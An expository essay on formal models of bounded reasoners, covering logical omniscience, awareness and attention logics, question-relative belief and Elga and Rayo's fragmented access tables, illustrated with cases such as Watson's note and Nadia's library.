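# Attention as a limit on logical inference by bounded agents

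## Why a reasoner with limits cannot see everything its beliefs entail

A bounded agent is a reasoner with limited time, memory and processing capacity. Such an agent has not worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. For example, a student can accept the axioms of arithmetic and have no opinion on a theorem that follows from them. This is partly because the agent attends to only a few sentences at any moment, called the salient sentences. It sees what follows directly from those, and must turn to other sentences to reach more distant consequences. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have built formal models of this process, largely because the standard theory of rational belief and choice cannot represent an agent that has not finished reasoning.

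### Watson and the note

Elga and Rayo (2021) illustrate the difficulty with a story in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Watson has never thought about the problem, experienced logicians need hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. He then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. He can look at the note, which takes a tiny bit of extra effort, or answer without looking.

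Watson is obviously allowed to look, but standard Bayesian decision theory implies that he is not. The theory describes an agent by its credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and by the utilities it assigns to outcomes. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. A rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The conclusion about Watson follows in four steps.

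1. A rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability, and by those axioms every logical truth has probability 1.
2. The sentence that states the solution to Moriarty's problem is a logical truth, so Watson's credence in it is already 1.
3. Suppose that survival is worth 100 to him, that death is worth 0, and that looking costs 1. Answering at once has an expected utility of 1 × 100 = 100. Looking first and then answering has an expected utility of 100 − 1 = 99.
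4. Since 100 is more than 99, looking is irrational.

The exact figures do not matter, because any positive cost produces the same ranking. A real person in Watson's position, with four candidate answers and no idea which is right, would have a credence of about ¼ in each. Guessing would then be worth 25, and looking would still be worth 99. Attaching probabilities to sets of possible worlds instead of sentences, as some versions of the theory do, does not help, because the solution is true at every possible world and the set of all worlds has probability 1.

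### Logical omniscience and logical uncertainty

The theory makes Watson logically omniscient, meaning he believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what he believes. The second condition is called closure under consequence. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) gives the usual counterexample to closure, a first-year student who believes the Peano axioms of arithmetic without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, although the axioms plausibly entail the theorem.

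In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring trace logical omniscience about credences to two principles. The first is that the agent is certain of every tautology, and the second is that if A entails B, the agent is at least as confident of B as of A. Both follow from the axioms that Dogramaci (2018) sets out in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*: logical truths have probability 1, no probability is negative, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities when A and B exclude each other. To derive the second principle, suppose A entails B. Then A excludes not-B, so the probability of "A or not-B" is P(A) + P(not-B), which equals P(A) + 1 − P(B). Since no probability exceeds 1, P(A) ≤ P(B). This holds however hard it is to see that A entails B, which is why the principle is too strong for people.

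The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Hacking replied that the problem is entirely general and also arises for logical consequence.

Watson and Savage's bettor both have logical uncertainty, which the theory leaves out. This is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. The bettor could in principle work out the digit with a pencil, whereas someone wondering how a die has landed under a cup will have to lift the cup, however long she thinks. Observation can also remove logical uncertainty, as Watson's note would.

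Dogramaci discusses an example from David Christensen that contrasts missing a fact with failing to draw an inference. Cherry and Kelly are both confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly is also confident that she herself is near a grizzly cub, but Cherry has no confidence in that. Neither of them is confident that Kelly is in danger. Cherry has not made a lapse of reason, since she is missing a fact, but Kelly has made a serious one, since she has both of the facts she needs and has failed to put them together.

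Christensen used the case to defend omniscience. He argued that if Kelly's mistake is irrational, a reasoner free of all such mistakes would be logically omniscient, and the standard theory describes that ideal reasoner. Elga and Rayo do not try to refute this, but they point out that looking at the note is still in some sense smart for Watson, given his limited abilities, and that the standard theory does not capture this sense. Dogramaci rejects the ideal itself. He argues that if "ideal" means that the theorist ignores human limits, as a physicist ignores friction, the idealisation makes the work easier but gives no reason to accept its absurd results. If it means a person who breaks no norm of rationality, that person need not have unlimited speed or memory, because "calculate faster" is not such a norm. He concedes that he has no deeper argument for this last claim and relies on the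 reader's grasp of the concept. Elga and Rayo's more modest position is enough for the study of bounded agents, because a theory of limited reasoners has to explain why Watson should look at the note, whatever is true of ideal reasoners.

### The chaining argument

The simplest repair is to drop the probability axioms and let Watson have any credences at all. He can then have a low credence in the solution, which makes looking worthwhile. But he can also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is irrational for anyone who understands the word "and". Some entailments are so obvious that a competent reasoner has to respect them. The natural compromise is to require Watson to respect only those.

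Elga and Rayo prove that no single credence function can meet this demand, and several other authors give related arguments. In the argument below, q(A) is the agent's credence in sentence A, and q respects the entailment from A to B when q(A) ≤ q(B).

- Premise 1: a rational agent has one credence function q, and q respects every obvious entailment.
- Premise 2: some entailments that are not obvious can be broken into a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next.
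- Premise 3: if one number is no greater than a second, and the second is no greater than a third, then the first is no greater than the third.
- Conclusion: q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ), so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), and q respects an entailment that is not obvious.

A small case makes the mechanism visible. Four colleagues are each either in or out of the office, and Maria is considering these sentences:

| | Sentence | Maria's credence |
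|---|---|---|
| A₁ | If Ann is out, Bob is in; if Bob is in, Cal is out; if Cal is out, Dee is in; and Dee is out. | 0.9 |
| A₂ | If Ann is out, Bob is in; if Bob is in, Cal is out; and Cal is in. | 0.9 |
| A₃ | If Ann is out, Bob is in; and Bob is out. | 0.9 |
| A₄ | Ann is in. | 0.5 |

Each sentence follows from the one above it by a single easy inference. Most people need a moment to get from A₁ to A₄, and before Maria has taken that moment, she might well trust A₁ at 0.9 and be undecided about A₄. Her credences then violate the obvious entailment from A₃ to A₄. She could put the drop at a different step, or spread it out as 0.9, 0.8, 0.65, 0.5, but her credence must still fall at some obvious step. If she must respect every obvious entailment, her credence in A₄ has to be at least 0.9 before she has thought about it. If there were four hundred sentences instead of four, the same rule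 would require her to be at least as sure of a hard theorem as of its axioms.

The compromise still fails if it allows small lapses. Suppose the rule lets credence fall by up to 0.01 at each obvious step. Credence can then fall from 1 to 0 over a hundred steps, so the rule does not constrain credence in the conclusions of long proofs. But someone certain of A₁ must still be at least 97 per cent sure of A₄, even without having worked it out. The rule also now permits slightly more credence in "sunny and windy" than in "sunny", the kind of mistake it was meant to exclude.

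Changing what the probabilities attach to does not help either. One proposal lets a limited agent treat as open some "impossible worlds", which are complete or partial descriptions of how things might be that break the laws of logic. Skipper and Bjerring show that such a world cannot break the difficult laws while respecting every trivial step of inference. If A is true at a world and B is not, although B follows from A through a series of trivial steps, then at least one of those steps must have a premise that is true at that world and a conclusion that is not.

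The argument can also be stated as a norm. Many people feel that a rational person must at least accept whatever follows from her knowledge by one simple step, such as modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B"). But chains of such steps can reach every consequence in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". So, as Dogramaci points out, anyone who accepts this rule is committed to requiring logical omniscience. Adapting an idea from Gilbert Harman, he proposes instead that a person must believe a simple or recognised consequence of her knowledge if she is interested in it or ought to be. Otherwise she may ignore it to avoid cluttering her mind. For example, Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, but she need not be interested in Fermat's theorem.

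That is the right kind of condition to add, but interest is too coarse. Dogramaci treats interest and attention as the same, and Watson's case shows that they differ. Watson is very interested in the answer to the problem, but he is not attending to the intermediate sentences that would lead him to it, and he cannot take an interest in any particular one until he has encountered it.

Premises 2 and 3 are beyond serious dispute, since ordinary proofs are chains of the required kind and the rest is arithmetic, so premise 1 is the one to question. Elga and Rayo give up the idea that one credence function guides the agent at all times, and pair different functions with different circumstances in what they call an access table. Skipper and Bjerring keep a single function, impose no logical constraint on it at a given moment, and describe how it can change when the agent reasons for up to n steps.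 A chain of inferences that each take at most n steps can take more than n steps in total. If the only rule is to infer a conjunct from a conjunction, then one step leads from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to "A and B", and another from "A and B" to "A", but no single step leads from the first to the last. An agent limited to one step can therefore be competent at both inferences and still not see that the first sentence entails the last.

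### Attention and four other limits

People miss consequences of their beliefs for many reasons, and limited attention is only one of them. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* describes a clear case of it. A poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Afterwards a friend explains that the bishop could reach a certain square, leaving only two replies, both of which would lose. The player already knew each of these facts. Schwarz attributes the mistake to a failure of access rather than ignorance. Four other limits can produce the same kind of failure, and each has a different remedy.

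A reasoner may lack the concepts she needs to draw a conclusion. A seventeenth-century physicist could not draw conclusions about quantum mechanics because she had no vocabulary in which to state them, and redirecting her attention would not have given her one.

A reasoner may fail to recall something she has learned. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an experiment by Macrae and MacLeod in which one group practised ten of twenty "facts" about a fictional island. That group remembered the ten practised facts better than a group that had practised none, but remembered the other ten worse. Someone who cannot recall a fact cannot reason from it, even if she is attending to the question it would answer. There is no sharp line between failures of recall and failures of attention, since a cue that shifts attention often brings a memory back. The chess player,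 though, would have granted each fact as soon as anyone mentioned it.

A reasoner may run out of time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Christopher Cherniak's calculation about a person who wants to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. There are about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years to check. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The large number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.) Even a person who always knew which case to check next would not finish. The time available also determines an agent's attention budget, the number of times it can shift its attention. Two reasoners with the same budget can attend to different sentences, and one may find a short proof that the other misses.

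Lastly, she may decline to pay for information from outside. Economists call this rational inattention. A shopper buys at the nearest store because comparing prices across town would cost her more than she expects to save. She could not work out those prices by reflecting on what she already believes. Watson's note is a mixed case. He pays for it as the shopper would pay for a price list, but he could have worked out everything in it himself with more time, so it has no value under the standard theory.

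### What a model of attention has to deliver

A model of agents like Watson needs to make them competent at small logical steps without making them omniscient. In Skipper and Bjerring's assessment, one early proposal demanded too much of agents and another too little. Daniel Garber restricted an agent's credences to the sentences that matter for the problem in hand, but he let those sentences combine without limit through "and", "or" and "not", so the agent still had to be certain of tautologies far too complicated for anyone to recognise. Hacking required agents to respect only the logical facts they know, so an agent who knows none meets the requirement however obviously incoherent its credences are. Attention provides a principled limit by tying the demand for competence to the sentences the agent has in mind. Someone with both "it is sunny" and "it is windy" in mind must see how "it is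 sunny and windy" relates to them.

The model also has to explain how people make progress by thinking. The standard theory leaves no room for this, since nobody can learn what she already knows. Schwarz recalls explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. He reports that none of the steps told her anything she didn't already know. The explanation gave her an order in which to consider these facts, and by the end she could see why the rule works.

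People can usually combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail when a task requires seven or eight. A model that only sorts beliefs into separate compartments does not explain this difference. It must also account for the number of facts the reasoner has to combine.

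## Attention as a filter on conclusions: formulas, clusters, questions and topics

The simplest way to add attention to a theory of belief is to keep the agent's information fixed and use attention to select which of its consequences the agent holds true. Logicians call everything this information entails the agent's implicit beliefs, and what the agent actually holds true its explicit beliefs. The two are the same for a logically omniscient agent, but a model of a bounded agent has to separate them. Logicians and philosophers have done so in four main ways: by sentence, by cluster of beliefs, by question and by topic.

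One small example is enough to compare them. Nadia knows that today is a public holiday and that if it is, the library is closed. Yet she is walking to the library to return a book. Let p be "today is a public holiday" and q be "the library is closed". Her information contains p and "if p then q", but she has not concluded q.

The case has two versions. In the silent version, it never occurs to Nadia to ask whether the library is closed. In the spoken version, a neighbour asks her, and she has to stop and think. In both versions, a good model should keep q out of her explicit beliefs until she has put the two facts together.

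### Awareness of sentences

Hector Levesque, who first proposed the distinction between implicit and explicit belief, explained it by the possibilities that an agent considers. His logic replaces possible worlds with situations, which can leave a sentence undecided or make it both true and false. Huang and Kwast set out his truth conditions in *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience*. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation it considers possible supports the truth of that sentence. It implicitly believes a sentence if the sentence holds in every complete and coherent situation compatible with the situations it considers possible.

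In Levesque's logic, Nadia can explicitly believe p and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q if she takes seriously a situation that makes p both true and false. "If p then q" amounts to "not-p or q". Such a situation supports p, and it supports "not-p or q" because it supports not-p, but it need not support q. This is the only way she can miss the conclusion, because anyone who explicitly believes p and "if p then q" also explicitly believes "q, or else both p and not-p". So Nadia must be taking seriously a situation in which today both is and is not a holiday. Huang and Kwast object that people do not normally consider such situations possible. Nadia misses the conclusion because she hasn't thought about the library, not because she is confused about the calendar.

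Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, introduced several logics for agents who are not omniscient, and one of them requires an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the version known as the logic of general awareness, the possible worlds are ordinary and coherent. The agent also has an awareness set, which is simply a list of sentences. The truth conditions are short:

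- The agent implicitly believes a sentence if it is true at every world compatible with the agent's information.
- The agent is aware of a sentence if it is in the awareness set.
- The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it.

In the silent version of Nadia's case, p, "if p then q" and q are all true at every world compatible with her information. Her awareness set contains the first two and lacks q, so she explicitly believes the premises but not the conclusion. This does not require her to consider anything incoherent.

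The logic gives the wrong result for the spoken version. The neighbour's question brings q to Nadia's mind, so q enters her awareness set. She already believed q implicitly, so she now meets both conditions for explicit belief. Under the logic, she therefore explicitly believes that the library is closed as soon as she has understood the question, without any further reasoning.

The trouble comes from confusing two senses of "aware". Kubono, Racharak and Tojo (2023), in *Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning*, distinguish "awareness of" some information, the ability to refer to it, from "awareness that" it is true, which comes from reasoning or observation. The neighbour makes Nadia aware of q, but she is not yet aware that q, and a model of inference should explain how she gets from one to the other.

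Many later logics use a stricter notion of awareness, on which an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every atomic sentence in it. This suits a reasoner who lacks concepts, such as a seventeenth-century physicist with no vocabulary for quantum mechanics. But it rules out even the silent version of Nadia's case. Anyone aware of "if p then q" is also aware of q, so an agent who explicitly believes both premises automatically believes the conclusion. A filter of this type can represent Nadia only if the modeller can include "if p then q" in the awareness set without including q.

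### Clusters that are never pooled

Fagin and Halpern also introduced a logic of local reasoning in 1985. It treats the agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict each other. Formally, a cluster is a set of possible worlds, and the agent believes a sentence if at least one cluster contains only worlds where the sentence is true. Pooling the clusters' information would mean intersecting these sets, which the agent never has to do.

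Suppose Nadia has a calendar cluster and a library cluster. The calendar cluster contains every world in which today is a holiday, including some in which the library is open. The library cluster contains every world in which "if p then q" is true, including some in which today is a working day and the library is open. Nadia believes p because of the calendar cluster and "if p then q" because of the library cluster. She does not believe q, because each cluster contains a world in which the library is open. The neighbour's question does not change this, because hearing a sentence does not merge two clusters. Local reasoning therefore gives the right answer in both versions.

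Dividing beliefs into clusters works by separating premises, so it helps only when an inference has more than one. Within a cluster, the agent is still omniscient. Maria needed a moment to get from A₁ to "Ann is in", but any cluster that supports A₁ also supports "Ann is in", because the second sentence is true at every world where the first is. Adding more clusters cannot make her believe a sentence without believing its consequences. The same problem arises for Watson, since the solution to Moriarty's problem is true at every world and so belongs to all of his clusters.

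The model also does not specify what the clusters are or what would join them. At some point on her walk, Nadia will stop and say, "Of course, it's closed." Fagin and Halpern's logic can describe her before that moment, with the two facts in separate clusters, and after it, with a cluster that contains both, but it has no rule that takes her from one state to the other. Elga and Rayo's access tables apply a similar idea to degrees of belief.

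### Questions and topics

The philosophers Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek propose that every belief is an answer to some question, and that an agent can have an answer ready for one question but not for another, even if the first answer settles the second. A question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. "Is today a holiday?" has two cells, and "Which day of the week is it?" has seven.

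In the simplest form of the truth condition, an agent believes a sentence relative to a question if (1) the sentence is a full or partial answer to the question, so that it never splits a cell, and (2) the agent's own answer to the question entails the sentence. Someone whose answer to "Which day is it?" is "Saturday" therefore also believes, relative to that question, that it is the weekend. She need not believe that the bank is shut, because the question does not separate worlds where the bank is shut from worlds where it is open.

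Under this condition, Nadia needs more than her two premises to deduce q, that the library is closed. She has answers to "Is today a holiday?" and "Does the library close if today is a holiday?", but neither question distinguishes worlds where the library is closed from worlds where it is open, so she does not believe q relative to either question.

Suppose she now combines the two questions. The combined question has three cells:

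- today is a holiday and the library is closed;
- today is a holiday and the library is open;
- today is not a holiday.

Her two answers together pick out the first cell, and the library is closed at every world in it. But q is still not an answer to the combined question, because the third cell contains some worlds where the library is closed and others where it is open. Nadia must also raise the question of whether the library is closed and combine it with the other two. The neighbour raises that question for her but does not combine it with the others. Question-sensitive belief therefore gives the right result in both versions, and it explains why someone can know both premises, hear the question and still need a moment to answer.

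In *Issues and Awareness*, Hulstijn represents the state of a dialogue by a set of possible worlds, for the facts, and a partition of that set, for the issues the speakers have raised. A statement removes worlds from the set, while a question makes the partition finer without removing any worlds. He uses this to explain how raising an issue makes people aware of what they already implicitly believed. For example, his readers know Bill Clinton is taller than Hulstijn because they have seen Clinton on television and Hulstijn in the lecture room, but they became aware of it only when he mentioned it.

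That seems right for Clinton's height, where hearing the question is enough to bring the answer to mind. It is less plausible for Nadia. Hulstijn keeps all the facts in one set, so Nadia's information already settles whether the library is closed, and the neighbour's question would make her aware of the answer at once. The two treatments differ in whether the agent keeps a single set of facts or a separate answer for each question. The agent still has something to work out after hearing the question only if the answers are kept separate.

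Even then, questions of logic cause trouble. A sentence that is true at every world does not divide the worlds, so the question "Is this the solution to Moriarty's problem?" has only one cell. Hulstijn notes that any answer resolves such a trivial issue, so Watson would count as having settled the matter before he began. This approach cannot account for Maria's case either. If her answer to the question of which of her four colleagues are in is A₁, then she already believes "Ann is in", because it follows from A₁ and is a partial answer to the same question.

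Francesco Berto and Aybüke Özgün's logic filters beliefs by topic. They developed it to explain framing effects, in which people take different attitudes to claims that are true in exactly the same situations. For example, a patient may accept an operation after hearing that 90 out of 100 patients survive it, but refuse after hearing that 10 out of 100 die. The logic combines two ideas from psychology and philosophy: some beliefs are active in working memory while others are inactive in long-term memory, and every belief has a topic as well as a set of worlds where it is true. Roughly, an agent actively believes a sentence if it is true at every world compatible with the information in play and its topic is part of the topic that working memory currently holds.

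Whether Nadia actively believes q depends on which premises are in her working memory. "If p then q" is about holidays and the library, so if that sentence is in her working memory, her active topic includes the library's opening. If p is active too, then q is true at every world compatible with her active information and she has its topic in mind, so she actively believes q in both the silent and spoken versions. In the model, she can fail to actively believe q only if a premise has stayed in long-term memory, for instance if she is thinking about the library's rules and has momentarily forgotten that today is a holiday.

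That may well be the most common way of making her mistake. It is hard to keep "today is a holiday" and "if today is a holiday, the library is closed" in mind together and miss the conclusion that the library is closed, but with seven or eight premises it is easy to miss what follows. Restricting beliefs by topic doesn't explain the difference, because the conclusion's topic is usually among those of the premises.

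### What an awareness set leaves unexplained

The main objection to filters targets the logic of general awareness, in which an awareness set can be any set of sentences. It may contain "it is sunny and windy" but lack "it is windy and sunny". A modeller can therefore write down a set that fits whatever a person believes and fails to believe, provided that her beliefs are compatible with some set of worlds. The set shows which conclusions are hidden from her, but not why they are hidden or what she would have to do to reach them.

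Huang and Kwast report that the computer scientist Kurt Konolige distinguished two readings of awareness. On the first, awareness is a filter on conclusions, so the agent computes every consequence of its beliefs and discards those outside the awareness set, perhaps because it has nowhere to store them. On the second, awareness guides the derivation, so the agent has a complete set of inference rules but does not pursue any line of reasoning that passes through a sentence outside the set.

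The two readings give different results in Maria's case. Suppose that A₁ and A₄ are in her awareness set, but the steps between them, A₂ and A₃, are not, and she has no other way to derive A₄. If awareness is a literal filter, she believes A₄ because it is a consequence and is in the set, but if awareness guides the derivation, she does not, because she cannot derive it. A bounded agent must be more like the second Maria, since an agent that could compute every consequence first would have no limits worth modelling. But Fagin and Halpern's truth condition describes the first, because it depends only on whether the sentence follows and is in the awareness set, not on whether the agent can derive it.

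One reply is that the set was always meant as a placeholder. As Huang and Kwast explain, Fagin and Halpern allow several readings of "the agent is aware of this sentence", including "the agent can compute whether it is true within time T". On that last reading the set is no longer arbitrary, because the agent's computing power determines what goes in it. Huang and Kwast treat awareness as a composite of attention, prejudice, reasoning ability and other factors. This is a fair defence of the logic as a notation, but the explanation then has to come from a theory of computation or psychology, and the logic contains neither.

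Lorini and Song's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* derives awareness from each agent's belief base, the set of sentences the agent has actually stored. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is in the base, and implicitly believes it if it is true in every state in the shared background that makes everything in the base true. The agent is aware of a sentence if every atomic sentence in it occurs somewhere in the base.

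Suppose Nadia's base contains only p and "if p then q". She implicitly believes q because it follows from the base, and she is aware of q because it occurs in the conditional. But she does not explicitly believe q, because it is not in the base. The neighbour's question changes none of this. Lorini and Song's logic therefore handles both versions by no longer equating explicit belief with implicit belief plus awareness.

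The arbitrariness remains, but it now lies in what the base contains. A base can contain "it is sunny and windy" without "it is sunny", a lapse that a competent reasoner does not make. Lorini and Song add an operation by which an agent privately expands its base, and Nadia's drawing her conclusion could be described as adding q. But nothing in the static definitions explains why she would add q sooner than a sentence that follows only after a long proof.

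Kubono, Racharak and Tojo argue instead that an agent who is unaware of something also cannot tell apart worlds that differ only in that respect. In their example, one shop owner knows of a new supply route that would halve the price of stock, and her rival has never heard of it. She can work out whether he will expand. Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, the rival can know that she can work this out, even though her reasoning depends on a route he has never heard of. Treating worlds with and without the route as indistinguishable to him removes this result.

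Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, apply the same idea to deduction by a single agent. Two students sit a geometry exam that asks, "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Both have learned the three facts the proof requires, but during the exam one student is unaware that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so she cannot complete the proof. The question has still made her aware of the sentence "angle x is 30 degrees", which follows from what she has learned. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows the answer.

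If Nadia is thinking about the library and has forgotten about the holiday, their repair works as follows. The example uses three worlds, and "if p then q" is true in all of them.

| World | Today | Library | What her information would settle there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | holiday | closed | that the library is closed |
| 2 | working day | closed | nothing about the library |
| 3 | working day | open | nothing about the library |

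On a working day, Nadia could not tell from her information whether the library was open, so she could not separate world 2 from world 3. While she is not thinking of the holiday, she also cannot separate world 1 from world 2, since they differ only in what day it is. Kubono and Tojo link worlds that the agent cannot separate for either reason. An agent explicitly knows a sentence if it is aware of the sentence and the sentence is true at every world it can reach through any chain of these links. Nadia can get from world 1 to world 2 and from there to world 3, where the library is open, so she does not know that it is closed. Once she remembers the holiday, the link between worlds 1 and 2 is removed. She can then reach only world 1, so she knows that the library is closed.

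This improves on the original filter, because a conclusion now depends on whether the agent has its premises in mind, but it still doesn't require the agent to reason. Kubono and Tojo define awareness by atomic sentences, so if Nadia has both premises in mind, she automatically has q, however the neighbour phrases the question. They also prove that explicit and implicit knowledge coincide for an agent who is aware of every atomic sentence, which makes such an agent omniscient again. Maria knows who Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee are, so she would see at once that Ann is in. In the same logic, anyone who is aware of a logical truth knows it, so Watson would know the solution as soon as he read the candidate answers.

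Kubono and Tojo say that this is outside their aim. They describe the students' knowledge after the reasoning is over, and they set aside the chess player who knows all the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many moves to search. They briefly introduce operations that add atomic sentences to an agent's awareness or remove them, but only to compare kinds of knowledge. The logic doesn't determine which sentence the agent will become aware of next, or how one thought might lead to another. Other logics deal with the chess player by making each inference use up some of the agent's resources.

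### Attention to events

Logicians have also modelled attention in a different sense, as noticing what happens. Someone who overlooks a notice on a door misses new information, whereas Nadia missed a consequence of information she already had. In Christensen's example, Cherry and Kelly differ in the same way.

*Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) starts from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. People watch a video of a ball game and count the passes by players in white. Partway through, a person in a gorilla costume walks through the group. About half of the viewers do not see the gorilla, and many are surprised to learn they missed it.

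Belardinelli and Bolander use dynamic epistemic logic, which represents beliefs by possible worlds and an event by a set of versions of what might be happening. After an event, the model pairs each world with each version of the event that could occur in it. An agent's beliefs then depend on which versions she considers possible. Belardinelli and Bolander add an atomic sentence for each agent and each fact, stating that the agent is paying attention to whether that fact holds. Two principles then govern what she learns.

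- Attentiveness: if the agent attends to a fact that the event reveals, she considers possible only versions in which the event reveals it and she is attending to it.
- Inertia: if she does not attend to the fact, she considers possible only versions that reveal nothing about it.

In their example, Ann counts fifteen passes and attends to nothing else, but believes she is attending to everything. Bob has seen the video before and attends to both the passes and the gorilla. Afterwards, Ann believes there were fifteen passes, has no opinion about a gorilla, and wrongly thinks Bob has none either.

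Real viewers often go further and conclude that there was no gorilla. To capture this, Belardinelli and Bolander replace inertia with a principle of default values. For each fact, an agent's default is to believe that it holds, to believe that it does not, or to keep her earlier opinion. If Ann's default is that there is no gorilla, she finishes the video believing there was none, because she assumes she would have seen it. They suggest that a rescue robot could use such a model to recognise that a doctor absorbed in treating a patient believes there is no fire.

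This version limits attention to atomic facts. Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025), in *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)*, extend it to sentences of any complexity, including sentences about what other people believe or attend to. An agent attends to one set of sentences, an event reveals another, and she learns whatever is in both. She can attend to what one colleague says about a job applicant and ignore what another says about the same applicant. They also make the models much smaller. With n agents, a standard model of the revelation of a single fact needs at least 2ⁿ versions of the event, one for each combination of attentive and inattentive agents, which is over a million for twenty agents. They instead attach conditions on attention to the links between versions, so the size of the model grows only in proportion to the number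 of agents.

The set of attended sentences looks just like Fagin and Halpern's awareness set, and Belardinelli and colleagues say that the two frameworks are equivalent in their static part. But the attention set restricts only what an agent learns from an event, whereas an awareness set restricts the beliefs she already has.

Those standing beliefs are still closed under consequence. Both logics include the axiom that an agent who believes p and believes "if p then q" also believes q, and a rule by which agents believe everything that is provable. Suppose that Nadia walks past a banner announcing the holiday and a notice saying that the library is closed, and attends only to the banner. If she already believes that the library closes on holidays, both logics imply that she now believes it is closed. They can therefore explain why she lacks a premise, but not why she would believe both premises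 and lack the conclusion. When Belardinelli and colleagues mention attending to a mathematical theorem, they mean learning from someone else that it is true, for example in a research talk, rather than proving it.

Default values make the omission more visible. Suppose Nadia's default is that the library is open unless she attends to a notice saying otherwise. She attends to the banner but misses the notice, so the only versions of the event she considers possible are those in which today is a holiday and the library is open. But she believes the library closes on holidays, so none of the worlds she considered possible fits any of those versions. She is left with no possible worlds, and an agent with no possible worlds believes every sentence. Belardinelli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for agents who learn that one of their beliefs was false, and suggest ranking worlds by plausibility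 as a remedy. A real person in Nadia's position would more probably keep walking because she hadn't connected the assumption with the rule.

The two dynamic logics contribute an observation to the study of deduction, namely that people are poor judges of what they have missed. Ann, for example, thinks she attended to everything. Schwarz's chess player may likewise have looked for threats, found none and assumed there were none, when he had not considered the right square. A default assumption that nothing has been missed would explain why people stop thinking too early, although neither logic applies it to reasoning.

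Neither logic limits how much an agent can attend to at once. Belardinelli and colleagues leave this for future work, but point out that if an agent can attend to at most n sentences and an event reveals more than n, the model needs an ordering that determines which ones she takes in. They also note that an agent with limited resources may be able to attend to each of two sentences separately but not to both together. In their logic she can still infer whatever follows from the two sentences, because she automatically combines what she has learned. A reasoner like Nadia could miss the conclusion, since she might think about the holiday at breakfast and about the library's rules on the way there, but never about both together.

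## Separate bodies of belief for separate conditions

Elga and Rayo have a theory of rational choice for people like Nadia, and their main example is a crossword. Two solvers, Rita and Sam, each need a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Rita writes "dreamt". Sam leaves the squares blank, although he knows that "dreamt" is an English word and knows how to spell it. He would spell it correctly in an essay, and he would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT.

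Rita and Sam have the same information about the word, so a list of what each of them knows can't explain why only Rita fills in the squares. A single degree of belief can't explain why Sam leaves the squares blank but writes "dreamt" in an essay without hesitating. If he has a high credence that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling, he should fill in the squares. If he has a low one, he should hesitate when he writes the word in the essay.

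Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare such cases with a telephone book. A book sorted by name and a book sorted by number can contain the same listings, but only the second lets a reader quickly look up who has a given number. Memory is often one-sided in the same way. In their example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When he hears her name, he can give the apartment number at once, but when someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't produce the name.

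### Access tables and the rule for choosing

An access table pairs each choice condition with a probability function. Part of Sam's table might look like this, with made-up figures:

| Choice condition | Sam's credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling |
|---|---|
| Working on the clue, "dreamt" salient | 0.99 |
| Working on the clue, "dreamt" not salient | 0.05 |
| Writing an essay about a dream | 0.99 |

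Each row of the table represents a whole probability function but shows only one of its values. Every function obeys the probability axioms and assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds, but functions in different rows can disagree. The idea comes from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who suggested that one mind can contain several bodies of information, or fragments. Each fragment is internally coherent and guides the person only in some situations.

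Under Elga and Rayo's fragmented choice rule, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the row for her present choice condition. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 to Sam, a blank 0, and a wrong answer −5 because it spoils the crossing words. While "dreamt" is not salient, writing it in has an expected utility of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.25, so he should leave the squares blank. If a friend mentions the word, the first row applies and the expected utility is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 = 9.85, so he should write it in.

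The same rule lets Watson look at Moriarty's note, because his row for the last seconds before noon can leave him unsure of the answer. If an agent's table has only one row, the rule is the same as the standard one.

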